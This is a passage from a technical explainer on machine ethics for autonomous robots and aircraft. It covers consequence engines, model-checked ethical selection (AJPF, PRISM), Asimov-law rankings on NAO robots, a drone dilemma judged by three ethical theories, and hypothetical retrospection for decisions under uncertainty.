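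The e-puck chose again at every moment, so it rescued no one even though each choice was reasonable on its own. The aircraft agent would be less likely to fail in this way because it keeps to a plan until the plan fails.

### Predicting what other people will do

The engine's scores depend on how it models people. Winfield (2018), in *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind*, explains that the model is very simple and assumes a person keeps the same speed and direction until something gets in the way.

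This was good enough for a robot travelling along a corridor among five others that moved at random. The engine updated their positions every half second. The robot took a slightly longer route, but the chance of another robot coming inside the safety distance fell to zero.

The model did worse when two robots with consequence engines approached each other. They passed without trouble in four of five runs. In the other, both turned the same way at once because each had predicted that the other would go straight, and they dodged back and forth before getting past. The intruder that matches the aircraft's turns poses a similar problem, because a simulation that assumed it would fly straight would wrongly label the first turn as safe.

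In some later experiments, the robot could call out "danger!" If the person replied "ok, understood", the robot reclassified them from irresponsible to responsible and let them walk on. This respects the person's choice, but someone who replied without understanding the warning would get no help.

### Separating the choice from the simulation

The original e-puck program scored each action with a single weighted sum that included progress towards the goal, danger to the robot and danger to the people, rather than applying the if-then rule directly. This mixed the ethics with ordinary navigation, and the only evidence that the ethics worked came from tests.

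In 2015 Dennis and colleagues, now including Winfield, rewrote the selection logic as a separate agent that AJPF could check. It filters the actions in stages. Let *A* be the set of possible actions, and let *H*(*a*) and *R*(*a*) be the total severity of the predicted outcomes of action *a* for humans and for the robot:

*A*₁ = { *a* ∈ *A* : *H*(*a*) ≤ *H*(*b*) for every *b* ∈ *A* }

*A*₂ = { *a* ∈ *A*₁ : *R*(*a*) ≤ *R*(*b*) for every *b* ∈ *A*₁ }

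The first stage keeps the actions that are least bad for humans, and the second narrows these to the ones that are least bad for the robot. The robot then takes the remaining action that brings it closest to its goal.

Unlike the aircraft's policy, this order ranks outcomes first by who is harmed and then by how badly. Any harm to a human therefore outweighs the loss of the robot. Dennis and colleagues point out that it might be acceptable for a robot to move "too close" to a person to avoid its own destruction, but their language cannot express this exception. The language also has no contexts, so an outcome is equally bad in every situation.

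The robot adds up the severity scores for humans, which brings back the problem of choosing weights. With the scores from the hole experiment, two collisions (8) are better than one fall (10), but three collisions (12) are worse.

### The chance of a fall

AJPF needs a world with a finite number of states, so Dennis and colleagues replaced the laboratory with a five-by-five grid. The hole was in the centre, and the robot and two humans started along one side. At each step, the robot could move to any square, and each human had a 50 percent chance of moving towards the hole.

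AJPF confirmed that the robot always reached its target. It could not confirm that the humans never fell, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and a human in danger. The property that did hold, as Dennis summarised it in her 2023 talk, is that a human never falls as long as the robot has a safe route to them every time it detects that they are in danger.

This does not show how often a fall happens, so the researchers exported the model to PRISM, a probabilistic model checker. PRISM also checks every branch, but it gives each one a probability and can calculate how likely an outcome is. The first human never fell, while the second fell with a probability of 0.71875.

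The grid gave much better results than the e-pucks had:

| Outcome | E-puck tests | Grid model |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person stays out of the hole | 58% | 100% |
| Both stay out | 9% | 28% |

Dennis and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the crude grid, where the robot can reach any square in one step. In the laboratory, the robot failed mainly because it lost time hesitating between two people, but on the grid, switching between them delays it very little. PRISM's figure is exact for the grid but a poor estimate for the e-pucks.

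The second human's falls show another weakness, which is that the simulation looks only one action ahead. Nobody is in danger at the start, so the robot heads for its goal and moves to the far corner, which puts the hole between it and that human. The simulation correctly predicts that this move harms nobody, but not that it may make a later rescue impossible.

### Checking the choice without a world

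The researchers also checked the selection agent on its own. They gave it four unnamed actions and let each have any combination of four predicted outcomes: a human in the hole, the robot in the hole, a human in a collision, or the robot in a collision. Each action then has 16 possible labels, which makes 65,536 combinations for four actions. AJPF explored them all and confirmed properties such as this one, in slightly simplified notation:

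□((B selected(*a*₁) ∧ B human_falls(*a*₁)) → (B human_falls(*a*₂) ∧ B human_falls(*a*₃) ∧ B human_falls(*a*₄)))

The agent may select an action that it predicts will put a human in the hole only if it predicts the same outcome for every other action. Under a second property, it may select an action that puts the robot in the hole only if every alternative puts the robot or a human in the hole, or involves a human in a collision.

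These two properties have the same gap as the four for the intruder scenario. Suppose one action causes a human collision and drops the robot in the hole, while another causes only the human collision. A faulty agent could choose the first and still satisfy both properties, because the second also causes a human collision.

The main advantage of the check is that it does not depend on the grid, so it applies to any robot that uses this agent, however the outcomes are predicted. For the same reason, it provides no evidence that the predictions are right.

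### A robot that asks for better options

Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) moved the consequence engine to NAO robots, which are small humanoids, but still combined the predictions into one score. In 2019 Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, replaced that score with explicit rules and gave the robot a planner. Their ethical layer sits between the part of the controller that proposes tasks and the part that carries them out:

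1. The controller proposes tasks, such as walking to one of two objects.
2. A simulation module predicts how close each task would bring the person and the robot to danger, and how close the robot would get to its objective.
3. If every task leaves the person too close to danger, the ethical decision module calls a planner module.
4. The planner proposes three points on the person's predicted path where the robot could step in. The first is the earliest point it can reach in time, and the other two are further along.
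5. The simulation module tests these new tasks too, and the decision module selects the best of the whole set.

This robot simulates its ordinary tasks first and calls the planner when it predicts harm, whereas the aircraft agent calls its planner only when its ordinary plans have run out. The robot's approach seems better when there is time to run the simulation.

A fourth module, the *ethical black box*, keeps a log, like an aircraft's flight recorder. It stores timestamped records of positions, the tasks considered, the predictions for each, and the beliefs, rules and comparisons behind the choice. After an accident, an investigator could compare the predictions with what happened to find out whether the robot predicted badly or chose badly.

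### Asimov's laws as a test code

Bremner and colleagues ranked the tasks by the three laws of robotics from Isaac Asimov's science fiction. They chose these laws because they are simple and well known, but acknowledge that the laws have obvious shortcomings as a real code of ethics. The first law protects humans from harm, including harm through the robot's inaction. The second requires the robot to obey humans, and the third requires it to protect itself. When two laws conflict, the earlier one takes priority.

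The decision module compares tasks one law at a time, as the aircraft agent compares breaches from the worst rank down. The predictions are distances, which rarely tie exactly, so the module treats any distance beyond a threshold as good enough. If *d*(*t*) is the predicted distance between the person and the danger under task *t*, and *T* is the threshold, the comparison amounts to this:

*t*₁ is better than *t*₂ under the first law if min(*d*(*t*₁), *T*) > min(*d*(*t*₂), *T*)

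With a threshold of 1.5 metres, the robot treats tasks that leave the person 2 and 3 metres from danger as equally safe, and uses the second law to choose between them. But if one task leaves the person 1.00 metres from danger and another leaves them 1.01 metres away, the robot chooses the one with the extra centimetre, even if that means disobeying its orders and endangering itself.

As printed, the formal definition favours the task that leaves the person closer to danger. This must be a misprint, like the reversed ranks in the aircraft's runway program, because the accompanying explanation and the robot's behaviour both contradict it.

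Two extra rules apply when the laws leave a tie. If the person is far from danger, the robot chooses the task that gives it the longest wait before the person arrives, which leaves a margin for errors in the predicted times. If the person is close to danger, it chooses the task with the shortest walk, because a NAO may fall over while walking.

### Five trials

The tests used two NAO robots, one of which played the person, in an area of 3 by 2.5 metres. Object A was dangerous and object B was safe. The ethical robot walked at about 4 centimetres a second, twice as fast as the other, which made interception easier.

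| Situation | What the ethical robot did |
|---|---|
| The person stands still, and the robot's own goal is A | Went to B instead |
| The person stands still and orders the robot to A | Went to A |
| The person walks towards A, and the robot's goal is B | Stopped the person, then went to B |
| The person walks towards A and orders the robot there too | Stopped the person, then went to A |
| As in the third row, with the supplementary rules added | Stopped the person further along the path, then went to B |

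Each row describes one trial, which Bremner and colleagues call representative of several with the same settings. The trials show that the program can follow the laws in order, but they don't give a success rate like the one from the 33 e-puck runs.

In the third trial the robot considered walking to A, to B or to one of the three interception points. A, B and the furthest interception point left the person too close to danger. The other two interception points put the robot itself in danger, and it chose the one that kept it further from the danger.

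In this trial, the robot slightly misjudged the walking times and reached the person from the side instead of waiting in their path. The rescue still worked because the ethical layer repeated its simulation about once a second and corrected the target. With the supplementary rules, the robot chose a point that allowed a longer wait and met the person directly on the path, although closer to the danger. An aircraft planner that labelled its plans only once could not correct its mistakes this way.

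### Every ordering of two or three tasks

To verify the decision module, Bremner and colleagues automatically translated its Python code into a model for AJPF. For each law and every pair of tasks, AJPF tried three possibilities: the first task is better, the second is better, or they tie. The check used no distances. With three laws, two tasks give 27 combinations. Three tasks form three pairs, so they give 27³, or 19,683, before counting the supplementary rules.

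The property for the first law, with its tasks in the order that the explanation requires, is:

□(B current(*t*₁) → ¬P(*t*₂ better for the person than *t*₁))

The module must never select a task if another would be better for the person. Similar properties allow it to disobey an order only to keep the person safe, and to endanger itself only to keep the person safe or to obey an order.

With two tasks, each check took 43 to 52 seconds and covered 1,192 states. With three, the researchers stopped the check after a week. One problem was that AJPF also tried impossible orderings, in which task 1 beats task 2, task 2 beats task 3 and task 3 beats task 1. The module selects no task in such cases, so a property requiring it to select one failed quickly.

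The researchers then assumed that the comparisons never form a cycle, in which one task ranks above a second, the second above a third, and the third above the first. This is reasonable because each task has one distance for each law, and comparing numbers cannot produce a cycle. All the properties then held for three tasks, but each of the three checks based on Asimov's laws took between 64 and 76 hours and covered 1,708,076 states.

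The check covers three tasks, but the module chooses among all the tasks, and the rescue trials had five. Bremner and colleagues consider three sufficient because the planner adds three. A fault that appears only with four or more tasks is unlikely in a program that compares them two at a time, but the check doesn't rule it out.

More importantly, AJPF supplied the results of the comparisons itself, so the check didn't cover the code that compares two distances with the threshold. If a programmer had copied the misprinted definition into that code, the robot would have ranked options higher when they left people closer to danger, and all three properties would still have held.

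### When the labels are wrong

The simulation module assumes that the person is walking in a straight line to one of the objects, and takes the object nearest that line as their destination. If the person sets off towards the safe object and then turns towards the dangerous one, the simulation predicts no harm until they turn, so the module doesn't call the planner before then. By the time the prediction changes, the robot may be too far away to help, even though the module's choices were correct given its predictions.

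A ranking also makes missing labels especially harmful. The agent prefers a plan with no listed breach to any other, so if every plan is in fact harmful, it will pick one whose harms the planner missed. Suppose the planner has a probability *p* of missing all the harms of any one plan, and that these errors are independent. With *n* harmful plans, the probability that at least one appears harmless is:

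1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 5 percent, this is about 14 percent for three plans and 40 percent for ten. Giving the agent more plans makes it more likely to have a good one, but also more likely to choose a bad one by mistake.

Simulation also suits only some kinds of harm. In 2018 Dennis and Fisher noted that it can predict collisions but is not effective at establishing risks to a person's free will. They proposed a separate *evidential reasoner* to assess the options for each kind of concern, such as safety or privacy, and an *ethical arbiter* to make the choice. The evidence could include how certain and severe a harm is and how many people it affects, details that the aircraft's labels lack. Engineers would have to verify both the arbiter and the accuracy of the reasoners, but they could do so separately.

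A monitor can check some assumptions while the robot is working. Bremner and colleagues describe a method that uses one written specification to produce both the model checker's model of the robot's surroundings and the monitor. If an assumption fails, the monitor detects that the robot is in a situation the verification didn't cover. It could detect a circular ordering, but would probably miss a harm that no sensor reports.

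### Newer planners and language models

The 2019 planner can generate few plans other than stepping in front of somebody, and Bremner and colleagues say its method does not generalise well. More general planners for BDI agents now exist. *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)* (2025) presents a tool that generates plans in AgentSpeak, another BDI language, from a goal stated in logic. This logic can express what an agent can guarantee whatever others do. That could suit an aircraft facing an intruder, if someone could model the intruder's possible moves.

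*Exploiting GenAI for Plan Generation in BDI Agents* (Ciatto, Aguzzi and colleagues, 2025) extends AgentSpeak agents so that they can get new plans from a language model while running. It also examines how knowledge passes between the model and the agent. A language model would be a more flexible ethical planner than a fixed list of plans, but the agent would still need labels for the harms.

In NatBDI, a system described in *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025), people still write the plans, in a restricted form of ordinary language. A language model judges whether a plan's condition follows from the agent's beliefs. A similar model could perhaps judge whether a plan breaches a concern such as "do not harm people". If that model made a mistake, the agent would label the plan wrongly, much like the errors from the drone's model that mistook pipes for birds.

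In a related task, a language model describes the problem in PDDL, the standard input language for planning software, and the software writes the plan. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a 2026 survey, reports that on the Planetarium benchmark most of these descriptions followed PDDL's grammar, but only 24.8 to 34.2 percent described the right problem. These results suggest caution about relying on language models here.

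Existing software can check that a plan solves the problem as described, but it cannot detect that the description left out the people in a field. A plan to land in that field would pass the check without being labelled as harming people, and the agent would choose it even if its ranking had been perfectly verified.

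## A drone dilemma judged by three ethical theories

Even an accurate prediction of harm doesn't settle what an aircraft should do, because people disagree about how harms should count. Dennis and colleagues dealt with this by giving their agent a single ranking. Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier (2018), in *Embedded ethics*, took a different approach. They described a military drone in a dilemma and worked out how each of three ethical theories would judge its options:

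- *Utilitarian ethics* judges a decision by its consequences. The best decision does the most good or the least harm.
- *Deontological ethics* judges the decision itself, whatever its consequences. A lie can be wrong even if it helps somebody.
- The *doctrine of double effect* sometimes permits a decision with a harmful side effect. The harm must not be the means to the good result, and it must be in proportion to that result.

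The researchers define a dilemma as a situation in which every decision overrides some moral principle. They accept that ranking norms can settle some conflicts, such as when a motorway has a minimum speed of 80 km/h but black ice calls for 30 km/h at most. But they write that "dilemma situations cannot be solved by prioritizing norms". The aircraft agent can at least use a ranking to make a choice in such a situation, though whether that choice counts as a solution depends on whether people accept the ranking.

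### From a decision to its effects

The model starts from *facts*, which have two opposite values, such as "humans safe" and "humans harmed". A list of facts describes a state of the world. A *decision* is a choice to act or to do nothing. It leads to an *event*, which can change some of the facts, and the resulting state is the *effect*:

decision → event → effect

Bonnemains and colleagues separate decisions from events so that the model also covers cases where the machine does nothing while something else causes harm. They assume that the machine has complete information about every possible decision and its effects, and that all human lives are equally valuable.

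The designer then adds values by marking the facts in each effect as positive or negative and stating which facts are preferable to which. Some facts, such as those about lives and those about buildings, are too different to compare directly. The designer can sort these into *fields* and rank the fields. Each theory's test then classifies a decision as acceptable, unacceptable or undetermined.

### The missile and the launcher

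In the dilemma, an enemy has programmed an automatic missile launcher to attack an allied ammunition factory of great strategic value. The drone's goal is to destroy the launcher, but before it can, a missile takes off towards a supply shed near some civilians.

The drone can put itself in the missile's path. This would save the civilians but destroy the drone, and the launcher would then probably attack the factory. The drone can instead pursue its goal and destroy the launcher, which would protect the factory but let the missile harm the civilians.

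| Fact | If the drone interposes itself | If it pursues its goal |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | Safe | Harmed |
| Drone | Destroyed | Undamaged |
| Goal | Not reached | Reached |
| Factory | Threatened | Not threatened |

For the utilitarian test, let Pos(*x*) and Neg(*x*) be the sets of positive and negative facts that follow from decision *x*, and let ≻ mean "is preferable to". Decision *x* is better than decision *y* if:

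Pos(*x*) ≻ Pos(*y*) and Neg(*x*) ≻ Neg(*y*)

The better decision must therefore bring both the greater good and the lesser evil. If a decision brings only one of these, both decisions are undetermined. A utilitarian who added up good and harm on one scale could still choose then, so this test is stricter than many versions of utilitarianism.

Without a ranking of fields, the test cannot compare the civilians with the factory, so it leaves both decisions undetermined. Bonnemains and colleagues then rank humans above goods, a field in which they include the drone, its goal and the factory. This ranking makes interposing acceptable and pursuing the goal unacceptable.

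The deontological test requires the designer to label each decision bad, neutral or good. A decision passes if it is neutral or good. The researchers assume that both of the drone's decisions are good, so both pass. The model has no procedure for working out these labels. If the designer labelled leaving the civilians to the missile as bad, the deontological verdicts would match the utilitarian ones.

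Under the doctrine of double effect, a decision must satisfy three rules:

1. The decision is good or neutral in itself.
2. No negative fact is a means to a positive one.
3. The negative facts are proportional to the positive ones, meaning that they are less important or about as important.

Interposing breaks rule 2, because the drone's destruction is what saves the civilians. The rule makes no exception for small harms, so breaking a window to rescue somebody would also violate it if the designer counted the broken window as negative. Bonnemains and colleagues acknowledge that the rule forbids self-sacrifice, and ask whether people shouldn't expect a machine to sacrifice itself when a human life is in danger.

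Pursuing the goal satisfies rules 1 and 2, because the harm to the civilians does nothing to help destroy the launcher. Rule 3 is harder to apply, since it has to compare one harm with three benefits. The researchers offer two criteria:

- *Each-for-one:* every harm must be proportional to at least one benefit.
- *One-for-each:* every benefit must have at least one harm that is proportional to it.

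They assume that harm to the civilians is proportional to saving the factory but not to saving the drone. Pursuing the goal therefore passes under each-for-one and fails under one-for-each. The full set of verdicts is:

| Decision | Utilitarian, humans above goods | Deontological | Double effect, each-for-one | Double effect, one-for-each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpose | Acceptable | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
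| Pursue the goal | Unacceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable | Unacceptable |

### Judgements hidden in the inputs

Some of this disagreement comes from the values the researchers entered, not from the theories. They ranked humans above all goods in the utilitarian test, but in the proportionality rule they treated harm to humans as at most about as important as the factory. If no goods could justify harm to humans in that rule either, pursuing the goal would fail under both criteria, and the doctrine would forbid everything the drone could do.

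The one-for-each criterion also has a fault, because an additional harm can make a failing action pass. In an example from the same paper, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a heavy man into its path. The researchers assume that the man's death is proportional to saving the five, but that becoming a murderer is not. If becoming a murderer were the only harm, the push would fail. When the man's death is also counted, the push passes, because the criterion requires only one proportional harm.

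The drone's attack on the launcher would likewise pass if it also broke a nearby window, provided a broken window is proportional to each benefit. An extra harm should never make a decision more acceptable, so each-for-one seems the better criterion. But it doesn't count harms either, so any number of them can be proportional to the same benefit.

Bonnemains and colleagues are open about the subjective choices in their model. They argue that writing the theories formally makes these choices easier to find, and they locate them in several places:

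- **Facts:** people choose and calibrate the sensors, interpret the data and decide which facts matter.
- **Preferences:** a fact about humans outranks any fact about goods, however small the injury or large the loss.
- **The nature of a decision:** reporting a criminal is not the same as reporting someone in 1945.
- **Consequences:** nobody can list them all, so the designer decides which effects to include and whom they concern.
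- **Proportionality:** it depends on the situation and on personal convictions, and the two criteria can give different answers.

The model also treats every effect as certain, although it may be unclear how many civilians are near the shed or whether the missile would harm them. *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026) lists this kind of uncertainty as an open research problem. Its example is a monitoring drone whose designers may not know how much it disturbs wildlife.

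### The same dilemma under the aircraft's ranking

Neither group applied the aircraft agent's ranking to this dilemma, but it is easy to do by hand. The ranks have to be hypothetical, because Dennis and colleagues assumed that their agent would operate only in civilian settings. A policy might have four concerns: do not harm people, do not lose the drone, do not fail the mission and do not expose the factory. Pursuing the goal breaches only the first, and interposing breaches the other three.

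Let *p* be the rank of the concern about people and *m* the highest rank among the other three. The agent then chooses as follows:

- If *p* > *m*, it interposes itself.
- If *p* ≤ *m*, it pursues its goal.

When *p* and *m* are equal, the worst breaches are equally serious, but interposing has more breaches in total, so pursuing the goal wins. The agent therefore saves the civilians only if people rank strictly above everything else. Different policies reproduce most of the theories' verdicts:

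| Policy | Agent's choice | Verdict it reproduces |
|---|---|---|
| People rank above the drone, the mission and the factory | Interpose | Utilitarian, humans above goods |
| The factory ranks level with people or higher | Pursue the goal | Double effect, each-for-one |
| People and the factory are the only concerns, with equal ranks | Tie | Deontological |
| No possible policy | Reject both | Double effect, one-for-each |

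The general order that Dennis and colleagues proposed in 2013 puts people first, so it would make the drone interpose itself.

In practice, though, the agent might never consult its ranking, because attacking the launcher is presumably an ordinary plan that still works. The drone would continue its mission whatever the ranks were, unless a programmer had foreseen the missile. Bonnemains and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the drone has already recognised the dilemma, but they do not specify how.

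### One policy or several theories?

A ranking lets the aircraft choose a plan whenever the planner returns one, but a set of theories may leave it with no permitted option. In the case of the man in front of the trolley, the doctrine of double effect forbids both pushing him and doing nothing, so it gives no more guidance than a pure veto.

Bonnemains and colleagues conclude that no single theory is enough, and they suggest voting systems, game theory or multi-criteria methods as ways to compare the verdicts. An earlier workshop paper by Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier, *How ethical frameworks answer to ethical dilemmas*, also covers the version of the trolley case in which someone can divert the trolley towards one person. With one vote per theory for each decision it finds acceptable, the results would be:

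| Dilemma | Votes for acting | Votes for the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Divert the trolley, or do nothing | 3 | 1 |
| Push the man, or do nothing | 1 | 1 |
| Interpose the drone, or pursue its goal (each-for-one) | 2 | 2 |
| Interpose the drone, or pursue its goal (one-for-each) | 2 | 1 |

The vote is decisive when the trolley can be diverted, but it ties when the only way to stop it is to push the man. For the drone, the result depends on which proportionality criterion the designer picked. The vote also gives deontological ethics extra weight, because rule 1 of the doctrine of double effect repeats the deontological test, so any decision that deontological ethics forbids loses two of the three votes.

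Conflicting verdicts are more useful to people than to an aircraft acting alone. Bonnemains and colleagues propose that a machine that shares control with a human operator could present the arguments for and against each decision, including some the operator might not have considered. This requires time and a working radio link. People can also apply several theories before they build a machine. *Meaningful human control of drones* (Steen, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2022) applies four ethical perspectives to the design of an unarmed military drone and the software that supports its operator.

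People should probably use the theories to evaluate a single policy before flight, and the aircraft should follow that policy in the air. They could apply a proposed ranking to cases like the missile dilemma, see which theories its choices conflict with, and decide whether they still want it. Not everyone would accept the resulting policy, but the people who approve it would at least know about these conflicts.

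### Later work on drones

*Engineering Responsible And Explainable Models In Human-Agent Collectives* (2023) applies model checking to teams of people and drones, using a utilitarian principle and a do-no-harm principle. In one of its dilemmas, a drone above a football match has a few seconds of battery left. It can crash into the stadium or climb above 500 feet and hit a small passenger aircraft. If the ranks from the aircraft agent's runway scenario applied here, the drone would crash into the stadium, because they rank hitting a manned aircraft as worse than hitting people.

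The model checker's traces and step-by-step simulations help an engineer understand why the system allowed or refused an action. The largest model has two teams with 11 agents in total.

Another option is to rank the theories. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, a 2025 framework for planning when actions have uncertain results, does this by assigning each moral theory a numerical rank as part of the planning problem. Theories can share a rank, so the ranking alone may not settle every disagreement. Someone also has to choose the order, which is at least as controversial as ranking people above property.

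Other researchers work on *ethics assurance*, which means gathering evidence that a system handles ethical risks acceptably. *REBAR* scores its search drone on 135 observable items derived from five ethical principles, and some items count towards more than one principle.

*Ethics Assurance in Swarm Engineering* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, considers simulated drones that herd birds away from the runways of Sydney airport. Each direction a drone could move in receives penalties, including one for possible injuries and one for breaking up the swarm. The injury penalty ranges from 121 to 130 and the swarm penalty from 41 to 70.

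The preprint warns against combining such penalties with fixed weights, which would treat the step from no injuries to one as equal to the step from 1,000 to 1,001. One of its alternatives uses a ratio:

*q* = swarm penalty / injury penalty

The ratio can range from about 0.315 to 0.579. Below a chosen *point of indifference*, such as 0.4, only injuries count, and above it, keeping the swarm together also starts to matter. This combines strict priority with a trade-off. However, because only the ratio matters, a direction with high penalties of both kinds can receive a low overall penalty, a drawback the preprint acknowledges. The preprint's other method, which merges the two numbers into a single code, gives such a direction a high penalty. The designer has to choose between the methods, much as Bonnemains and colleagues had to choose between criteria for proportionality.

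The preprint defines ethics assurance as grounds for confidence that identifying and mitigating moral risks will "enable mission success". This definition suits drones whose mission is to protect aircraft and birds, but it fits the missile dilemma badly because the drone can save the civilians only by abandoning its mission.

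## A library assistant: choosing when outcomes are uncertain

The missile dilemma assumes that the drone can predict exactly what each decision will lead to, but an aircraft in trouble rarely can. *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2023) criticizes the aircraft framework, which Dennis worked on, for not addressing how likely the different outcomes are.

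Suppose the aircraft is low on fuel and can reach two fields. The chance of hitting somebody is 1 percent if it lands in the first and 90 percent if it lands in the second. Both plans get the same label, because Dennis and Fisher use the labels for collisions that "might take place". Both landings also break the 500-foot rule, so they tie and the agent may choose either. If the first landing would also bend a wing, the agent has to choose the second.

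A more thorough planner would make this worse. Almost any landing has some tiny chance of hurting someone, so the planner would label every plan as a risk to people and choose between them based on lesser concerns. This problem didn't show up in the prototype because people wrote the labels by hand and chose which risks to list.

### Would the choice still be defensible afterwards?

Kolker and colleagues took their remedy from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. In *Hypothetical Retrospection*, Hansson (2007) argued that moral philosophers have mostly considered cases where people know the outcomes beforehand, and have left uncertain cases to decision theory. Decision theorists usually advise maximising *expected utility*, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. By this measure, if every death counts equally, a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 1,000 people is as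 bad as certainly killing one.

Hansson objects that companies rarely defend a fatal accident as an acceptable part of a plan that maximised total utility. They either admit they should have done more or blame somebody else.

He proposed that people imagine themselves after each possible outcome and ask whether their choice was morally acceptable, judging it by their present values and what they knew when they chose. They should look for an option that is acceptable from every such viewpoint. This test differs from ordinary regret, because someone who turns down a risky investment may regret it when the company booms and still have been right to turn it down.

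One of his examples is a factory owner who installs an expensive fire alarm in a temporary building. If there is never a fire, the owner can still defend the alarm because it might have saved lives. If there is a fire, the owner may wish they had installed sprinklers too, but can answer that a fire was improbable and that sprinklers would have used up money needed elsewhere.

Nobody can examine every possible future, so Hansson recommends looking for the ones in which each option would be hardest to defend. Sometimes no option is acceptable in all of them. Let *f*(*a*, *v*) be how seriously option *a* violates moral requirements as judged from viewpoint *v*, given the probabilities known at the time. His rule is then to choose the option with the smallest value of:

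max { *f*(*a*, *v*) : *v* is a viewpoint }

In other words, people should pick the option whose worst viewpoint is the least bad.

Imagining how a decision will look in hindsight adds nothing to the values and information people have today, so a sceptic could ask why they should do it. Hansson answers that hindsight makes people take the consequences more seriously. That is plausible for people, but imagining consequences vividly does not help a program. Kolker and colleagues give a different reason for machines to use the procedure: it both selects an action and produces a justification for it.

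### How one outcome defeats another

Their program represents a decision with seven ingredients, written ⟨*A*, *B*, *S*, *U*, *F*, *I*, *m*⟩:

- *A* is the set of available actions.
- *B* is the set of *branches*, the ways things could go. Each is a sequence of events, and each event changes one fact with some probability.
- *S* is the set of true-or-false facts that matter, and *I* gives their values at the start.
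- *U* contains the utilities, sorted into classes. Any utility in a higher class outweighs everything in the classes below.
- *F* contains the forbidden states, such as a broken law.
- *m* links each action to its branches.

Users can enter probabilities as numbers or as words. The words follow a scale by Sherman Kent, who studied the language of intelligence reports. "Probable" means 75 percent, give or take 12, and "almost certainly not" means 7 percent, give or take 5.

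For each branch, the program generates the argument that the action was acceptable even though it led there. It then compares this argument with those for the other actions. In the utilitarian version, branch *x* of action *a* defeats, or "attacks", branch *y* of action *b* if the answer to both of these questions is yes:

1. Did *x* turn out better than *y*, in the highest class where they differ?
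2. Was the expected utility of *a* at least as high as that of *b*, in that class and in every class above it?

These questions follow the printed algorithm because the paper's wording of them is backwards. For a forbidden state, *x* attacks *y* if *y* reached the state, *x* did not, and *b* was more likely than *a* to reach it.

In Hansson's example, someone can take an apple or toss a coin for a holiday in Hawaii. If they toss and lose, their choice can be attacked because the apple would have turned out better, but the attack fails because the toss had the better prospects. If they take the apple, the branch where they would have won the holiday attacks their choice successfully.

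An action's score is the total probability of its branches that survive:

Acceptability(*a*) = 1 − Σ *P*(*y*), over the attacked branches *y* of *a*

The program chooses the action with the highest score.

### The night before the test

Kolker and colleagues tried the program on an imaginary university library with an automated assistant. A student logs on to revise for a test the next morning. The other students started revising a month ago, and the assistant detects that they all borrowed the same book. It can either recommend that book, which means using their borrowing records without permission, or ignore the pattern.

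If the assistant recommends the book, there is a 60 percent chance that the student uses it. The chance of passing is 70 percent with the book and 30 percent without it. There is also a 5 percent chance that the other students find out about their data. Multiplying these figures gives eight branches:

| After a recommendation | The others never find out | The others find out |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the book and passes | 0.399 | 0.021 |
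| Uses the book and fails | 0.171 | 0.009 |
| Does not use it and passes | 0.114 | 0.006 |
| Does not use it and fails | 0.266 | 0.014 |

The student's overall chance of passing is therefore 54 percent. If the assistant ignores the book, there are two branches, passing (30 percent) and failing (70 percent).

The researchers ran five tests with different ethical settings. They report the choices and some of the scores, and the rest follow from the printed utilitarian algorithm:

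| What matters | Expected utility: recommend, ignore | Acceptability: recommend, ignore | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing (+1) | 0.54, 0.30 | 1, 0.3 | Recommend |
| Passing (+1), others finding out (−1) | 0.49, 0.30 | 1, 0.3 | Recommend |
| Passing (+1), others finding out (−5) | 0.29, 0.30 | 0.513, 1 | Ignore |
| Others finding out (−1), in a higher class than passing (+1) | −0.05, 0 in the higher class | 0.95, 1 | Ignore |
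| Passing (+1), with misuse of data forbidden | 0.54, 0.30 | 0, 0.3 | Ignore |

In the first test, a student who fails without the book can complain that a recommendation would have given them a better chance. This complaint defeats the failing branch, which has a probability of 0.7, and leaves a probability of 0.3 undefeated. A student who fails after a recommendation has no such complaint, because ignoring the book would have given them a worse chance.

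The third test is so close that the assistant would recommend the book if the chance of discovery were 4.7 percent instead of 5. On Kent's scale, the 30 percent chance of passing without help is "probably not", which covers anything from 20 to 40 percent. A librarian who entered words instead of numbers would have no sound basis for either choice.

The last test combines two theories. Recommending the book always misuses the data, so the rule against misuse defeats all eight of its branches. The researchers suggest that this rule could come from data protection law or from the doctrine of double effect, which applies because the misuse is the means of helping the student. The utilitarian objection about failing still counts against ignoring the book, so neither action is fully acceptable. Ignoring it wins by 0.3 to 0. The printed algorithm for combining theories would give ignoring the book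 a score of 1, because it cancels two attacks that point in opposite directions. This doesn't change the choice here, but it might in a closer case.

### Expected utility by a longer route

In all four purely utilitarian tests, the assistant picks the action with the higher expected utility in the highest class, as the algorithm guarantees. The second question blocks any attack on that action by one with lower expected utility in that class, so the best action keeps all its branches while every other action loses at least one. Only an exact tie in expected utility could change the result.

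The program thus uses the method that Hansson wanted to replace, at least when it applies a utilitarian theory alone. It adds a way to combine theories and an explanation that people can follow. If somebody complains that another action would have avoided a harm, the program can show that the other action was more likely to cause harm.

The score also differs from Hansson's own fallback rule. One landing might have a 60 percent chance of hitting a person, and another a 90 percent chance of bending a wing. If a programmer entered both harms as forbidden states, the first landing would score 0.4 and the second 0.1, so the aircraft would risk hitting the person. This happens because the score adds up probabilities regardless of how bad each violation is. Under Hansson's rule, the aircraft would presumably risk the wing instead, which is far easier to defend afterwards. Utility classes would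 also give the right answer, but the program would then be comparing expected utilities again.

### Two simpler repairs for the aircraft

The least disruptive repair is to have the planner label a plan as a risk to people only if the chance of hitting someone exceeds a threshold of, say, 5 percent. The agent would still receive yes-or-no labels, so its program would not change and the existing checks in AJPF would still apply. In the opening example, the landing with a 1 percent chance of hitting someone would no longer be labeled a risk to people, so the agent would choose it.

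However, the result depends heavily on where people set the threshold. Suppose landing A has a 2 percent chance of hitting someone and will certainly damage the aircraft, while landing B has an 8 percent chance of hitting someone and does no other harm. Both landings break the 500-foot rule.

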